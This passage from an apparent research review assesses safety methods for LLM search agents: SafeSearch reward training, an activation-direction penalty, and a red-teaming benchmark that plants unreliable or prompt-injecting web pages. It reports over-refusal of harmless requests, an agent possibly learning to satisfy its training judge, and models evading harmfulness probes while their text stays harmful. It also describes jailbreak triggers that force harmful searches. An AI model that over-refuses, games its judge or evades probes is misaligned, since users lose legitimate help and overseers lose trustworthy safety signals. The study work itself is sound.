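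On these figures, the 7B agent almost stopped giving harmful answers and was as accurate as the utility-only agent. On StrongREJECT, 0.2% is less than one answer in the set of 313. Search Block, the query filter the same team tested, lowered the utility-only agent's rate on RRB by only about two points.

The 3B agent improved much less. Compared with utility-only training, its harmful rate fell by 72% on RRB and 76% on StrongREJECT but only 45% on WildTeaming, even though the harmful training prompts came from WildTeaming. Nearly half of its answers to the WildTeaming jailbreaks were still harmful. Its accuracy stayed within about 1.5 points of the utility-only agent's.

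SafeSearch did more than undo the harm that search had added. Its trained agent gave harmful answers far less often than the plain 7B model with no search tool, which gave them to 16.2% of the requests in RRB and 81.7% of those in WildTeaming. Most of the improvement on WildTeaming must come from the model learning to resist jailbreaks, which it could presumably have learned without a search tool. Training the plain model on the same harmful requests would have shown how much the search setting adds, but the team didn't do this.

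### What each part of the reward adds

The team also trained versions of the 7B agent with parts of the reward removed. Without the helpfulness term, every safe answer receives 4.0 before scaling, so a flat refusal scores the same as a useful reply.

| Reward on harmful requests | Harmful rate: RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | Helpfulness: RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
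| Full SafeSearch reward | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 2.69 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| No query term | 8.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.42 | 2.36 | 2.25 |
| No helpfulness term | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.81 | 1.70 | 1.45 |
| Final safety label only | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.84 | 1.61 | 1.38 |

The agent trained with only a final safety label had rates of harmful output about as low as the full method's, so a developer who cared only about harmful answers wouldn't need the query term. However, the agent's answers were close to flat refusals.

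Adding the helpfulness term made the answers more useful but also more often harmful, because the agent now had a reason to attempt fuller, riskier answers. The rate of harmful answers on RRB rose from 3.0% to 8.9%. Adding the query term as well lowered it to 2.2%. Helpfulness rose on RRB and StrongREJECT and fell slightly on WildTeaming.

The query term seems to help only when combined with the helpfulness term. When the team added it to the final safety label alone, harmful rates rose slightly on two of the three sets, and helpfulness hardly changed.

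Such a large effect from such a small term deserves some suspicion. Each figure averages three runs, but the paper also reports three runs for untrained models, so the runs are probably repeated tests of one trained agent. Repeated tests don't measure how much results vary between training runs, and reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different agents from the same settings.

Zhan and colleagues tried several values of λq, and every positive value gave lower harmful rates and higher helpfulness than zero, which is some evidence against pure luck. Larger values made accuracy on ordinary questions more variable. But if all of those agents were compared with a single agent trained at zero, an unlucky result for that one agent would make the query term look helpful in every comparison. Training several agents with the term and several without it would settle the question.

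### A retrieval gate learned from the reward

The trained agent also searched far less on harmful requests. The table shows the share of runs in which the 7B agent searched at least once.

| Reward on harmful requests | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (utility-only training) | 72.8% | 68.6% | 62.5% |
| Full SafeSearch reward | 21.8% | 4.9% | 8.5% |
| No query term | 41.9% | 27.9% | 31.5% |
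| No helpfulness term | 31.9% | 19.9% | 12.5% |
| Final safety label only | 15.3% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

The model has partly learned a retrieval gate from the reward. Much of this effect comes from the final safety label, which cut the search rate on RRB to 15.3% without any reward or penalty for queries. An agent that learns to refuse also learns to skip the search, because a refusal needs no research.

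Zhan and colleagues argue that the query term encourages safe searching and richer answers. This fits the results for agents trained without the helpfulness term, where adding the query term roughly doubled the search rate on RRB. But when the helpfulness term was present, adding the query term cut the rate from 41.9% to 21.8%. In the full method, the query term therefore works at least partly by discouraging search, which is consistent with its heavy penalty for unsafe queries.

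The agent learned to write better queries in some cases. When asked for the most effective methods of discrimination, the agent trained without the query term searched for "common methods of discrimination" and concluded that racial discrimination at work was an effective one. The fully trained agent declined to answer the question as written, then searched for ways to combat discrimination and recommended education and policy changes. It decided to redirect the conversation before it wrote the query, so the safe query resulted from better reasoning about the request.

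The gate appears to be selective. The paper doesn't give search rates for ordinary questions, but the fully trained agent got 54.9% of TriviaQA questions right, compared with 39.2% for the plain model, so it must still search often for trivia questions.

A learned gate could fail if something forces the agent to search, as Yang and colleagues' trigger does. None of SafeSearch's three test sets contains such a trigger. The agent's harmful rates might stay low even when it is forced to search, because it also learned to give safe answers. But it got little training on harmful requests after an unsafe search, since it rarely searched on such requests by the end of training.

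#### The effect on harmless requests

Training on refusals can make a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The team tested for this with 300 prompts from OR-Bench and used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals.

| 7B agent | Refusal rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.4% | 3.49 |
| Utility-only | 1.0% | 3.62 |
| SafeSearch | 12.1% | 3.49 |
| SafeSearch, no helpfulness term | 27.3% | 2.96 |

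The paper compares SafeSearch's 12.1% refusal rate on harmless requests favourably with published rates of over 40% for Qwen-1.5 models and over 90% for Claude 3 models. Those models are older, and a developer deciding whether to use SafeSearch would care more about the same agent without it. That agent, trained only for utility, refused about 1% of harmless requests.

Some of these refusals still contain useful help. One prompt was a request for harmless compounds that would look like a dangerous reaction when mixed in a YouTube video. The agent declined to explain how to imitate dangerous reactions but offered safe ways to get an impressive effect, and OR-Bench counts this response as a refusal.

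### Why the claimed reduction rose from 70% to 90%

According to the abstract of the conference version, published in March 2026, SafeSearch cuts harmful answers by over 70%. In the latest version's abstract, the figure is over 90% for the 7B model. The figure changed because the latest version has new harmful rates for that model; the reduction is calculated the same way.

| Requests | March version | March version, scored by Claude Sonnet 4 | Latest version |
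|---|---|---|---|
| RRB | 6.7% | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.3% | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| WildTeaming | 15.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% |

The March rates are 79%, 91% and 82% lower than the utility-only agent's, and the latest rates are 93%, 99% and 98% lower. Neither claim covers the 3B agent, whose reduction on WildTeaming was 45% in both versions.

It is unclear what produced the new rates. Both versions of the paper list the same PPO settings and report the same harmful rates for the untrained and utility-only agents. A stricter or more lenient judge would have changed those agents' rates too. Most likely, the team trained the 7B agents again. But the agents' accuracy on all three sets of ordinary questions is identical to the decimal in both versions, which would be a remarkable coincidence for new agents, and their search rates on harmful requests are also identical. These figures may therefore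 describe the older agents.

If so, the claims that SafeSearch nearly eliminates harmful answers and that it doesn't reduce accuracy may be based on results from different agents. Both versions support the weaker conclusion that the method makes a 7B agent much safer without losing accuracy. In both, the query term also lowers harmful rates when the helpfulness term is present, though by different amounts. In the March version, the rates fell from 10.2% to 6.7% on RRB and from 23.8% to 15.6% on WildTeaming.

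### Whether the agent learned to satisfy its judge

GPT-OSS-20B both trained the agent and scored it in the test, so the test scores would not show whether the agent had learned to exploit GPT-OSS-20B's mistakes. The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 is the only check for this that uses a different model.

The original judge's latest rate on WildTeaming is 1.9% and Claude's is 15.7%, but the two judges may have scored different agents. The March version contains the same Claude scores, alongside a rate of 15.6% from the original judge. If Claude scored the March agent, the two judges nearly agree about it, and the gap between 1.9% and 15.7% would reflect a difference between agents rather than serious overfitting to the judge. In that case, no independent judge would have confirmed the rates of around 2%. Claude's scores do support reductions of 79% to 85% compared with the utility-only agent,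 in line with the older claim.

The evidence of overfitting is stronger for helpfulness. In the March version, the original judge rated the SafeSearch agent's safe answers on RRB at 2.76, compared with 2.55 for the utility-only agent. Claude rated SafeSearch lower, at 2.27 compared with 2.38. On StrongREJECT, the original judge scored SafeSearch 0.38 points higher than the utility-only agent, while Claude scored both at 2.04.

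This doesn't mean that training made the answers worse, because the SafeSearch average includes replies to requests that the utility-only agent answered harmfully, and those are probably harder to answer both safely and usefully. But the paper's claim that its safe answers are more helpful on these two sets depends on the judge used to train the agent.

The agent's wording suggests one way this could happen. In both replies that the paper prints, the agent starts with "I will not provide" and then offers a constructive alternative. The judge's rubric gives 2 points for educating the user about safety and 3 for helpful alternatives, so the agent could easily score above 1 with a standard refusal followed by an offer of something else. Two examples are too few to show how common this formula is, and it is often a good way to respond.

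Claude did not score the agents trained without parts of the reward, so all the evidence for the query term comes from the judge that also labelled the queries in training.

### How far the results extend

The harmful training prompts and the WildTeaming test prompts come from separate parts of the same collection, so the test prompts were new to the agent, but it had trained on thousands of others that used the same jailbreak techniques. A low harmful rate on WildTeaming is therefore only weak evidence that the agent would resist new kinds of jailbreak.

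RRB and StrongREJECT are a better test of whether the training generalises, because they come from other sources. But their requests are plainly worded, and an agent that has learned to recognise disguised harmful requests should recognise undisguised ones more easily. The evaluation still lacks jailbreaks from outside WildTeaming.

The team trained only two models, Qwen-2.5 3B and 7B, and the larger one did much better. The method may work better on larger models, but the 3B agent's figures didn't change between versions, so the latest comparison may involve different training runs or settings for the two sizes. Even in the March version, the 7B agent's harmful rate on WildTeaming was less than a third of the 3B agent's. A larger model that already refuses most harmful requests would have less room to improve, so the extra refusals of harmless requests might be the more noticeable effect.

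All training and testing used the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The reward scores queries and answers but not the retrieved passages, so it doesn't directly train the agent to handle a dangerous page returned by a harmless query. On the open web, the agent would retrieve more such pages and have to rely on whatever it had learned from the final reward.

No other team appears to have published a replication with new training runs. Shen and colleagues tested COMPASS on the same kinds of requests, but COMPASS is a different method that trains on corrected steps, so its results can't confirm the effect of the query reward.

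### Other safety rewards for agents that use tools

Training an agent for safety while it uses its tools makes sense if tools weaken refusals in general. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text on three safety benchmarks, and found that they refused harmful requests less often with tools than without. The paper suggests that the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate, and that the model concentrates on reporting those results. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer restored some of the lost refusals. This lends some support to repeating the user's request after the pages a search agent retrieves, an idea that Nawal and colleagues left untested.

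*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains tool-using agents with a judge that compares whole rollouts in a group and gives each one 0 to 3 points for safety and appropriateness. Correct formatting earns up to 2 more points. A rollout loses points for each turn longer than 400 tokens, in proportion to the excess, with 1 point deducted for an 800-token turn.

The judge compares whole rollouts, so it can rank an agent that refuses at once above one that starts a harmful task and stops late. The SafeSearch reward is almost the same in these cases, at 0.5 for a refusal with no search and 0.4825 for a refusal after an unsafe query. However, if every rollout in a group is harmful, the least harmful one may still get a good relative score, whereas SafeSearch would penalise all of them.

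The length penalty could also conflict with safety. If a response carefully explains why a request is dangerous and suggests several alternatives, the penalty for its length might outweigh the extra reward it earns over a short refusal.

*RUBAS* (2026) gives each complete rollout four scores: tool-use safety, tool-input safety, response safety and helpfulness. A search agent's tool input is its query, so the tool-input score would serve the same purpose as SafeSearch's query-level reward. The tool-use score could cover the decision to search at all, which SafeSearch influences only through its other reward terms.

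*RUBAS* reports better safety with little loss of usefulness across several benchmarks and models. Its ablation tests indicate that the separate scores matter. They also indicate that training the agent on rollouts it produces as it learns matters, which favours reinforcement learning over training on a fixed set of examples. *COMPASS* reports good results for search agents trained on examples prepared in advance, so the advantage of reinforcement learning may depend on the kind of agent or the quality of the examples.

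## A training penalty taken from the model's internal state

SafeSearch's query-level reward depends on a second language model that judges every query. In the 2026 version of their paper, Yang and colleagues replace this judge with a measurement of a model's activations. They lower the reward when the activations show a pattern that accompanies harmful searches.

### Finding the direction

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, each list has 3,584 numbers. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. They often find that moving the point in a particular direction changes one kind of behaviour, such as refusal.

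Yang and colleagues looked for a direction that changes how harmful the queries are. They recorded the instruction-tuned models' activations at the marker that opens a query. They then averaged the activations over two sets of examples and subtracted one average from the other. They tried two pairs of sets:

- **Request direction.** One set has harmful requests ("How to make a bomb") and the other has ordinary ones ("How to make a meal"). Both include the trigger that forces an early search.
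- **Trigger direction.** Both sets have harmful requests, but only one includes the trigger. Without it, Qwen tends to refuse first and then search for something harmless.

The harmful examples came from 600 requests. Llama produced only a request direction, because without the trigger it usually refused and didn't search.

Neither direction isolates harm. The trigger direction also separates searches that open a response from searches that follow a refusal. The request direction may reflect other differences between the two sets, such as subject and phrasing.

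### Testing the direction by steering

To check that a direction affects queries, the team added it to the activations while the model was running:

h′ = h + α · d

Here h is the original activation, d is the direction, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. The team applied the push to every token, in one layer at a time, and scored the queries the models wrote for 271 other harmful requests under the trigger.

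The trigger direction worked best for Qwen, at layer 14 with α = 2. It raised search safety from 36.1 to 64.5 and the number of queries rated safe from 78 to 158 out of 267. For Llama, the request direction at layer 20 raised search safety from 27.6 to 54.5. Pushing the other way made queries less safe, lowering Llama's score to 18.8. This is good evidence that the directions affect queries rather than merely correlate with them.

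The change was sometimes formulaic, with about 22% of the steered Qwen queries gaining a phrase like "legal consequences of" and about 17% one like "ethical implications of". Steering with a refusal direction gave Qwen a slightly higher score of 66.5, but only because the model wrote refusals as search queries. The trigger direction is nearly at right angles to that refusal direction, which suggests that the model handles what to search for and whether to refuse somewhat separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports a similar split in chat models. Activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by how harmful the instruction is, and a few tokens later they cluster by whether the model will refuse.

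The paper defines each direction as harmful minus harmless, so adding one should make queries more harmful, but adding it made them safer. The team presumably reversed the sign for either the steering or the penalty without mentioning it. A penalty with the wrong sign would push the agent towards harmful searches.

### Turning the direction into a penalty

During training, the software computes this reward for each rollout:

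r = r_task − λ · max(0, ĥ · d̂)

- **r** is the reward used for training.
- **r_task** is the usual reward for a correct answer.
- **ĥ** is the activation at the marker that opens the query, scaled to length 1. It comes from a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model that processes the agent's text.
- **d̂** is the harmful search direction, also scaled to length 1.
- **ĥ · d̂** is their dot product, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).
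- **max(0, …)** turns negative values into 0, so a query on the harmless side earns no bonus.
- **λ** is the weight of the penalty. The team tried 8, 16 and 32 and used 16.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the harmful direction was (1, 0). An activation of (0.3, 7.5) has a length of about 7.51, so scaling it to length 1 gives about (0.04, 0.999). Its dot product with (1, 0) is 0.04, and the penalty is 16 × 0.04 = 0.64. A correct answer then earns 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 instead of 1. If the activation were (−0.3, 7.5), the dot product would be −0.04, so there would be no penalty and a correct answer would earn 1.

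The value of 0.04 is realistic because it is about the average among the training queries that received a penalty. At 0.0625, the penalty cancels the whole reward for a correct answer. The penalty is therefore a much stronger signal than SafeSearch's query term, which changes the total reward by at most about 0.06.

The penalty depends only on the question and the reasoning before the search, not on the words of the query. The software cuts the rollout off at the marker, before the query begins, and in these models a token's activation depends only on the text up to that token. GRPO compares rollouts for the same question, so only differences in the reasoning can give one rollout a lower penalty than another. The agent learns to write safer queries only if the reasoning that lowers the penalty also tends to lead to them.

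### What happened in training

Yang and colleagues first tracked GRPO training without a penalty. Over 200 steps, trivia accuracy rose and search safety under the trigger fell. By the end, the model's activations extended about 2.5 times as far along the harmful direction as those of the instruction-tuned model.

That figure is a ratio, and the paper doesn't give the starting distance, so the absolute shift could be small. The team also measured the shift at layer 28 for Qwen and layer 24 for Llama, although steering worked best at layers 14 and 20, where they later applied the penalty. Layer 28 is Qwen's last, just before the model outputs its next word, so a shift there may partly reflect the harmful words it is about to write rather than what causes it to write them.

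The team then trained both models with the penalty for 200 steps. They report that search safety returned to the level of the instruction-tuned model, with minimal loss of accuracy and 0.3% more computing per step. The table shows that level, with the trigger applied throughout.

| Model tested | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, in the steering test | 36.1 | 27.6 |
| Instruction-tuned and steered | 64.5 | 54.5 |
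| Instruction-tuned, in the penalty test | 37.0 | 22.5 |
| Trained to search with the penalty | 39.7 | 24.8 |

The restored level is low. Llama's 24.8 corresponds to a rating of about 2 out of 5, which means a very harmful query under the judge's rubric. At best, the penalty prevents search training from making the agent's queries more harmful. It doesn't make the agent safe under the trigger, and steering the instruction-tuned models produced far safer queries.

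It is also hard to tell how much damage the penalty prevented. The table of final scores omits the agent trained without it, which appears only in a plot. The table's comparison column is headed "no mitigation", but the caption identifies it as the instruction-tuned model. If the column instead shows the unpenalised agent, the penalty gained only 2.7 points for Qwen and 2.3 for Llama. How Llama compares with its instruction-tuned version also depends on the baseline used, since its score of 24.8 is above one of the two instruction-tuned scores and below the other.

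The other safety scores were mixed. Llama's refusal score was 74.8 with the penalty, compared with 79.2 for the instruction-tuned model, but its answers were safer, at 82.3 compared with 78.1. Qwen's refusal and answer safety scores were both within about a point of the instruction-tuned model's.

The largest fall in query safety that Yang and colleagues report also differs between their ICML conference abstract (82.4%) and the full paper (69.6%). In both, they claim that the penalty restores safety to the instruction-tuned level.

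#### Limits of the test

Each configuration was trained only once, so chance could account for gaps of two or three points. Training with the penalty was also short, covering 6,400 questions (200 steps of 32), whereas the settings for the main GRPO runs give about 515,000. A developer would need to know whether the effect lasts through training of that length.

The evaluation used the same trigger that had revealed the problem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attacks designed to get around the penalty. They also don't report whether the penalised agents became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

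### Why harmless questions can be enough

The penalty for harmful searching had an effect even though the agents trained only on ordinary trivia. Yang and colleagues explain that some ordinary queries still fall on the harmful side of the direction. Across training, 9.7% of Qwen's queries and 13.6% of Llama's did. GRPO could then favour rollouts without a penalty, and the habit might carry over to harmful requests.

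The agents do seem to have learned something that carried over to harmful requests, where they often rewrote queries into forms such as "consequences of" and "preventions of", much as the steered models did. But the penalty may not have been detecting harm in the training questions. In Qwen's first 25 steps, about 65% of queries were penalised, more than could plausibly be harmful in searches about trivia. By step 50, fewer than 1% were. Those first 25 steps would account for about 8 of the 9.7 percentage points.

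One reason could be that the penalty starts at zero, which may not be the natural boundary between the two groups, halfway between their averages. Another could be that the trigger direction also separates immediate searches from searches after a refusal, so a penalty on a trivia question might mean only that Qwen searched with little reasoning beforehand. In that case, the penalty may have taught Qwen to write more, or more cautiously, before searching. That could still improve safety, but it would be a less specific remedy than the paper describes.

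The method also uses harmful data. Finding the direction took 600 harmful requests, though the reinforcement learning uses none.

#### Adding harmful requests

The team tried two other mixtures of training data on Qwen. In one, they added 8,000 harmful examples to the ordinary questions. Answers to the harmful examples earned no reward, and a query on the harmless side now earned a bonus. This worked about as well as training on ordinary questions alone, but no better.

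In the other, they trained only on 32,000 harmful examples, and the agent stopped searching properly. It either made no search or typed the word "query" as its query. The agent had no reason to find anything because correct answers earned no reward. The penalty ignores the words of the query, so a meaningless query scored the same as a useful one that followed the same text. SafeSearch avoids this problem because it also rewards good answers.

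### The random-direction control

Yang and colleagues repeated the training with a random direction in place of the learned one. Search safety was no better than without a penalty, so they conclude that the improvement comes from the learned direction and not simply from having a penalty.

The control can't support that conclusion, because it was in effect a second run without a penalty. All 30,016 training queries had a negative dot product with the random direction, which the formula turned into zero. The run therefore doesn't show how penalties of the same size and frequency, but unrelated to harmful searching, would affect the agent.

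Yang and colleagues explain the zeros by saying that harmless queries lie on the negative side of any random direction. That is impossible, because the reverse of a random direction is just as random, and those queries would all lie on its positive side and draw a penalty. More likely, activations at the search marker all point roughly the same way, so a random direction tends to put them all on one side. This known property of language models is called anisotropy. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, correct for it before comparing directions.

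The paper lists a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the penalised runs and 0.001 for the main ones, though its names for the two settings differ slightly. The higher value could improve safety by itself, because it holds the agent closer to its starting point. If the random-direction run also used the higher value, its poor result counts against that explanation.

A better control would adjust the random direction's threshold until it penalised as many queries as the real direction, by the same average amount. Another control could keep the real penalties but shuffle them among rollouts. The claim would be much stronger if safety recovered only when penalties came from the real direction and were applied to their original rollouts.

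### A related penalty for reasoning models

Zhu and colleagues provide some independent support for the general idea. They fine-tuned models on harmless worked solutions in maths, code and general reasoning, and two Qwen-2.5 models became less safe. Their training penalty discourages movement along an internal direction that separates refusing from complying. The next table shows the share of 300 harmful prompts that each model complied with.

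| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

Here the restored level is fairly safe because the models started there. The penalty modestly reduced accuracy on graduate-level science questions, to 3.8 and 2.0 points below the original models'. Comparable training didn't produce the problem as the team defined it, a loss of safety with reasoning intact, in a 14B Qwen model or in the Gemma and Ministral models they tried.

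In the 3B model, penalising seven layers almost eliminated the movement in those layers, but the movement continued in later ones, and safety didn't recover until the team extended the penalty to 14 layers. Yang and colleagues penalise only one layer, but they measure that layer in a frozen copy of the model, which training cannot change.

### Activation-based and judge-based rewards compared

Training against a model's internal signals predates search agents. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) penalised sycophancy, which means putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. They lowered an answer's score when the reward model, the separate model that scores answers during training, showed signs of sycophancy in its activations.

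In *Features as Rewards* (2026), the nearest parallel to the search penalty, Prasad, Watts and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false claims. They labelled examples with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, and used the labels to train probes on Gemma's activations. The probes then supplied the reward during reinforcement learning. As in Yang and colleagues' method, the activations came from a frozen copy of the original model.

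#### Cost

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. The saving for a search agent would probably be smaller, because a judge like SafeSearch's GPT-OSS-20B is cheaper to run and doesn't need the web to assess a query. The probes also needed Gemini's labels before training could begin.

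Yang and colleagues' penalty is even simpler. It needs no trained probe, only one pass through the frozen copy and one dot product per rollout. It also generates no text, whereas a judge has to write out its verdict. GRPO normally keeps a frozen reference model in memory anyway, which may help explain why the overhead was only 0.3%.

A reward that takes little compute may not change the model much. Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer of them unprompted. The rest depended on probes that kept running after training, flagged doubtful claims and prompted the model to fix them. Yang and colleagues' agent runs with no such monitor.

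#### Ways to fail

Wording can mislead a judge, and Yang and colleagues found that their own evaluator sometimes overrated answers that presented harmful content in neutral language. But a judge at least receives the query, and developers can compare its verdicts with human ones. The equivalent check for Yang and colleagues' dot product would measure how well it predicts whether a query is harmful, and they don't report one.

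A signal from a model's activations can also stop working once the model is trained against it. Wehner and Fritz (2025) raise this concern in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable when it becomes a target. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports that when models were trained against a fixed probe, their activations moved to the safe side of the probe's boundary while their text stayed largely harmful.

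A frozen copy blocks this route, because the agent can change the copy's activations only by writing different text. But the agent could still learn to write text that lowers the penalty without making the search safer. For example, it might write that it is researching the subject for a safety report just before it sends a harmful query. The penalty would then reflect that sentence and not the query. Prasad and colleagues saw no such evasion in their experiment, though they think it might appear with more training. They also had the original model score each correction for clarity and relevance, which makes it harder to earn a reward with odd text.

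Developers could update the probe as the model changes, but *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum post, argues that regularly retraining it might produce models whose activations are hard for any probe to interpret. If the probe stays fixed during training, developers could probably train a new one afterwards to check the model. Yang and colleagues compute their direction once, so this check should be possible, though they don't report one.

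None of these studies compares the two kinds of reward on the same search agent, so it isn't known which makes queries safer. They could also be combined. Prasad and colleagues suggest using probes for most cases and a judge that needs more compute when the probe is uncertain. For a search agent, the judge could assess queries whose dot product falls near the threshold, along with a random sample of the rest to catch harmful queries that follow innocent-looking reasoning.

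## Tests on research agents facing unreliable web pages

An honest user can also get a harmful answer if the agent relies on an unreliable page. *SafeSearch: Automated Red-Teaming of LLM-Based Search Agents* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500.

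Unreliable pages turn up in ordinary searches. GPT-4.1 classed 4.3% of 8,933 top results for everyday queries as probable content farms, sites that publish low-value articles to rank highly. In another check, giving Qwen3-8B a search tool changed its yes-or-no answer to 46 of 1,000 health questions, mostly towards accepting risky treatments.

### How the SafeSearch benchmark works

The SafeSearch benchmark, which is unrelated to the training method from Zhan and colleagues, contains 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, prompt injection and misinformation. Each case has a harmless question, a bad outcome to look for, guidelines for writing an unreliable page that could cause it, and a checklist for judging the answer.

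In each test, the agent runs a real Google search and receives the top five results, followed by the unreliable page. If it searches again, the new results contain no planted page, so it has a chance to correct itself. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which GPT-4.1-mini, using the checklist, judges that the answer shows the bad outcome. Two of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, and GPT-4.1-mini agreed with one 96% of the time and with the other 98%.

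The team kept a case only if the planted page misled a simple agent built on Qwen3-8B and the same agent answered safely without the page. About 93% of the draft cases for prompt injection and harmful advice failed this check. The success rates therefore compare agents on pages already known to mislead a small model, and can't be used to estimate how often bad pages mislead agents in everyday use.

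### How often one bad page misleads an agent

The team tested 17 models in up to three set-ups. In the search workflow, software searches once for the user's exact words. With tool calling, the model writes up to three queries of its own. The deep research set-up splits the question into several queries, reviews the results and can repeat this for up to three rounds before it answers. The table shows attack success rates for the five models tested in all three set-ups.

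| Model | Search workflow | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |

With the planted page, GPT-4.1-mini gave the bad answer most often, in 90.5% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling did so least often, in 4.6%. Without the page, the agents gave the bad answer in 0.81% of runs on average, so the page caused nearly all the failures.

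Deep research looks safer than tool calling for every model except GPT-5-mini, but the number of searches may explain the difference. With a budget of nine searches, the unreliable page misled GPT-4.1-mini in 74.3% of tool-calling runs when the model could stop early, and in 36.7% when it had to use all nine. The page misled the deep research agent, which also had to make nine searches, in 46.2% of runs.

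The test favours long searches, because the planted page appears only once and each further search adds genuine results. The attack succeeded more often when the team planted the page in the last of three searches instead of the first. Even so, searching has a different effect here than on harmful requests, where more retrieval tends to produce more harmful answers. A retrieval gate that discourages follow-up searches could protect against malicious users but leave honest ones more exposed to a single bad page, unless it can tell their requests apart.

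### A warning in the prompt and a filter on the results

Dong and colleagues tested two defences on search-workflow agents. The first, a warning about unreliable websites added to the prompt, lowered attack success somewhat, but they called it largely ineffective. The second, a document filter that used GPT-4.1-mini to remove results it classified as unreliable, caught 44.2% of the planted pages (its recall) and cut attack success by about half.

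Those two figures are consistent because the agents almost never gave the bad answer without the planted page. Catching 44% of the pages should therefore prevent roughly 44% of the failures. The agents can also still answer the user's question from the genuine results.

Removing a page is much less effective against a harmful request, as with Zhan and colleagues' Document Filter, because the model may be willing to answer without the page. A filter for unreliable pages would also keep accurate pages that warn against a crime, and even those pages make some models' answers more harmful.

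The filter would probably catch fewer pages from a determined attacker, since the researchers found that most of the unreliable pages it caught were barely disguised. Recall also doesn't account for false alarms, which matter because most search results are genuine.

GPT-4.1-mini caught 44.2% of the planted pages when its only task was to find them, but it was the most easily misled model when it had to answer the user's question. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap. The gap suggests that a separate check is worth adding, even one that uses the same model as the agent.

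#### What GPT-5-mini did differently

To learn why GPT-5-mini was safer, the researchers examined summaries of its reasoning from 842 search-workflow runs. They report that 151 of the 178 runs in which the model did not reflect on the search results ended badly. That figure is probably a mistake, because it would bring the total of bad outcomes to 274, while the paper's two other breakdowns of the same runs both give 150.

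Swapping two numbers in the paper's table fixes the total. With that correction, 27 of the 178 runs in which the model did not reflect on the results (15%) ended badly, compared with 19% of the runs in which it did. Discussing the credibility of the sources has a clearer link with safety. When the summary included such a discussion, 15% of runs ended badly, compared with 35% when it did not. This is only a correlation, but it makes training agents to assess their sources look more promising than training them just to reason about the results.

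### Teaching an agent to choose its sources

*Careful Queries, Credible Results* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents WebFilter, which trains the agent to write queries that keep weak pages out of the results, rather than filtering documents after the search. The queries use search operators, such as "site:" to search one website or "after:" to exclude older pages. In the paper's example, a plain search for California's minimum wage finds a 2021 article with an outdated figure. Adding a date limit brings up a government page from 2025.

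The team trained Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO on ordinary questions. A rollout in the wrong format scores −1. For the others, the main part of the reward is:

0.4 · z + 0.2 · c + 0.4 · F1

Here z is 1 if a judge model marks the answer as correct, and c is 1 if it rates the operators as having improved the search. F1 measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer. If the total is zero but at least one query used an operator, the rollout scores 0.1.

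A fully correct answer found without operators therefore earns 0.8, and one found with useful operators earns 1. A wrong answer with no matching words earns 0.1 if the agent tried an operator and 0 if it didn't. The 0.1 bonus encourages the agent to try operators early in training. The agent would earn it even for restricting a search to a bad site, although the prompt tells it to prefer trusted sites.

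The share of queries with operators rose from under 10% to over 75%. On HotpotQA, WebFilter's F1 score was 55.1, compared with 52.8 for DeepResearcher, another agent trained on the live web. On Bamboogle it scored 73.1, compared with 71.0. DeepResearcher scored higher on TriviaQA and on MuSiQue, another set of questions that require combining facts. When a judge model assessed the answers, WebFilter led on all six test sets, sometimes by less than one point.

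The operators alone may not explain these gains. Training with the operator bonus but without the judge's part of the reward raised the HotpotQA score only from 49.4 to 50.6 and hardly changed the Bamboogle score. Adding the judge's part raised the scores to 55.1 and 73.1. But the judge also rewards correct answers, so the improvement could come from a better signal about correctness as well as from better sources.

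Dai and colleagues claim better answer quality and retrieval precision (the share of results that are useful). Their scores measure answer quality directly, but their evidence for precision is mostly indirect. The experiments include no harmful requests or planted pages, so they don't test whether the agent refuses a malicious user or resists a deliberate attempt to mislead it. More precise searches might even help a malicious user.

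The SafeSearch benchmark cannot test WebFilter fairly in its current form because it adds the planted page to the results regardless of the query. Even an agent that searched only Wikipedia would receive the page. A fairer version would leave the page out whenever the search operators in the agent's query excluded the page's site or date.

### Defences tested on deep research agents

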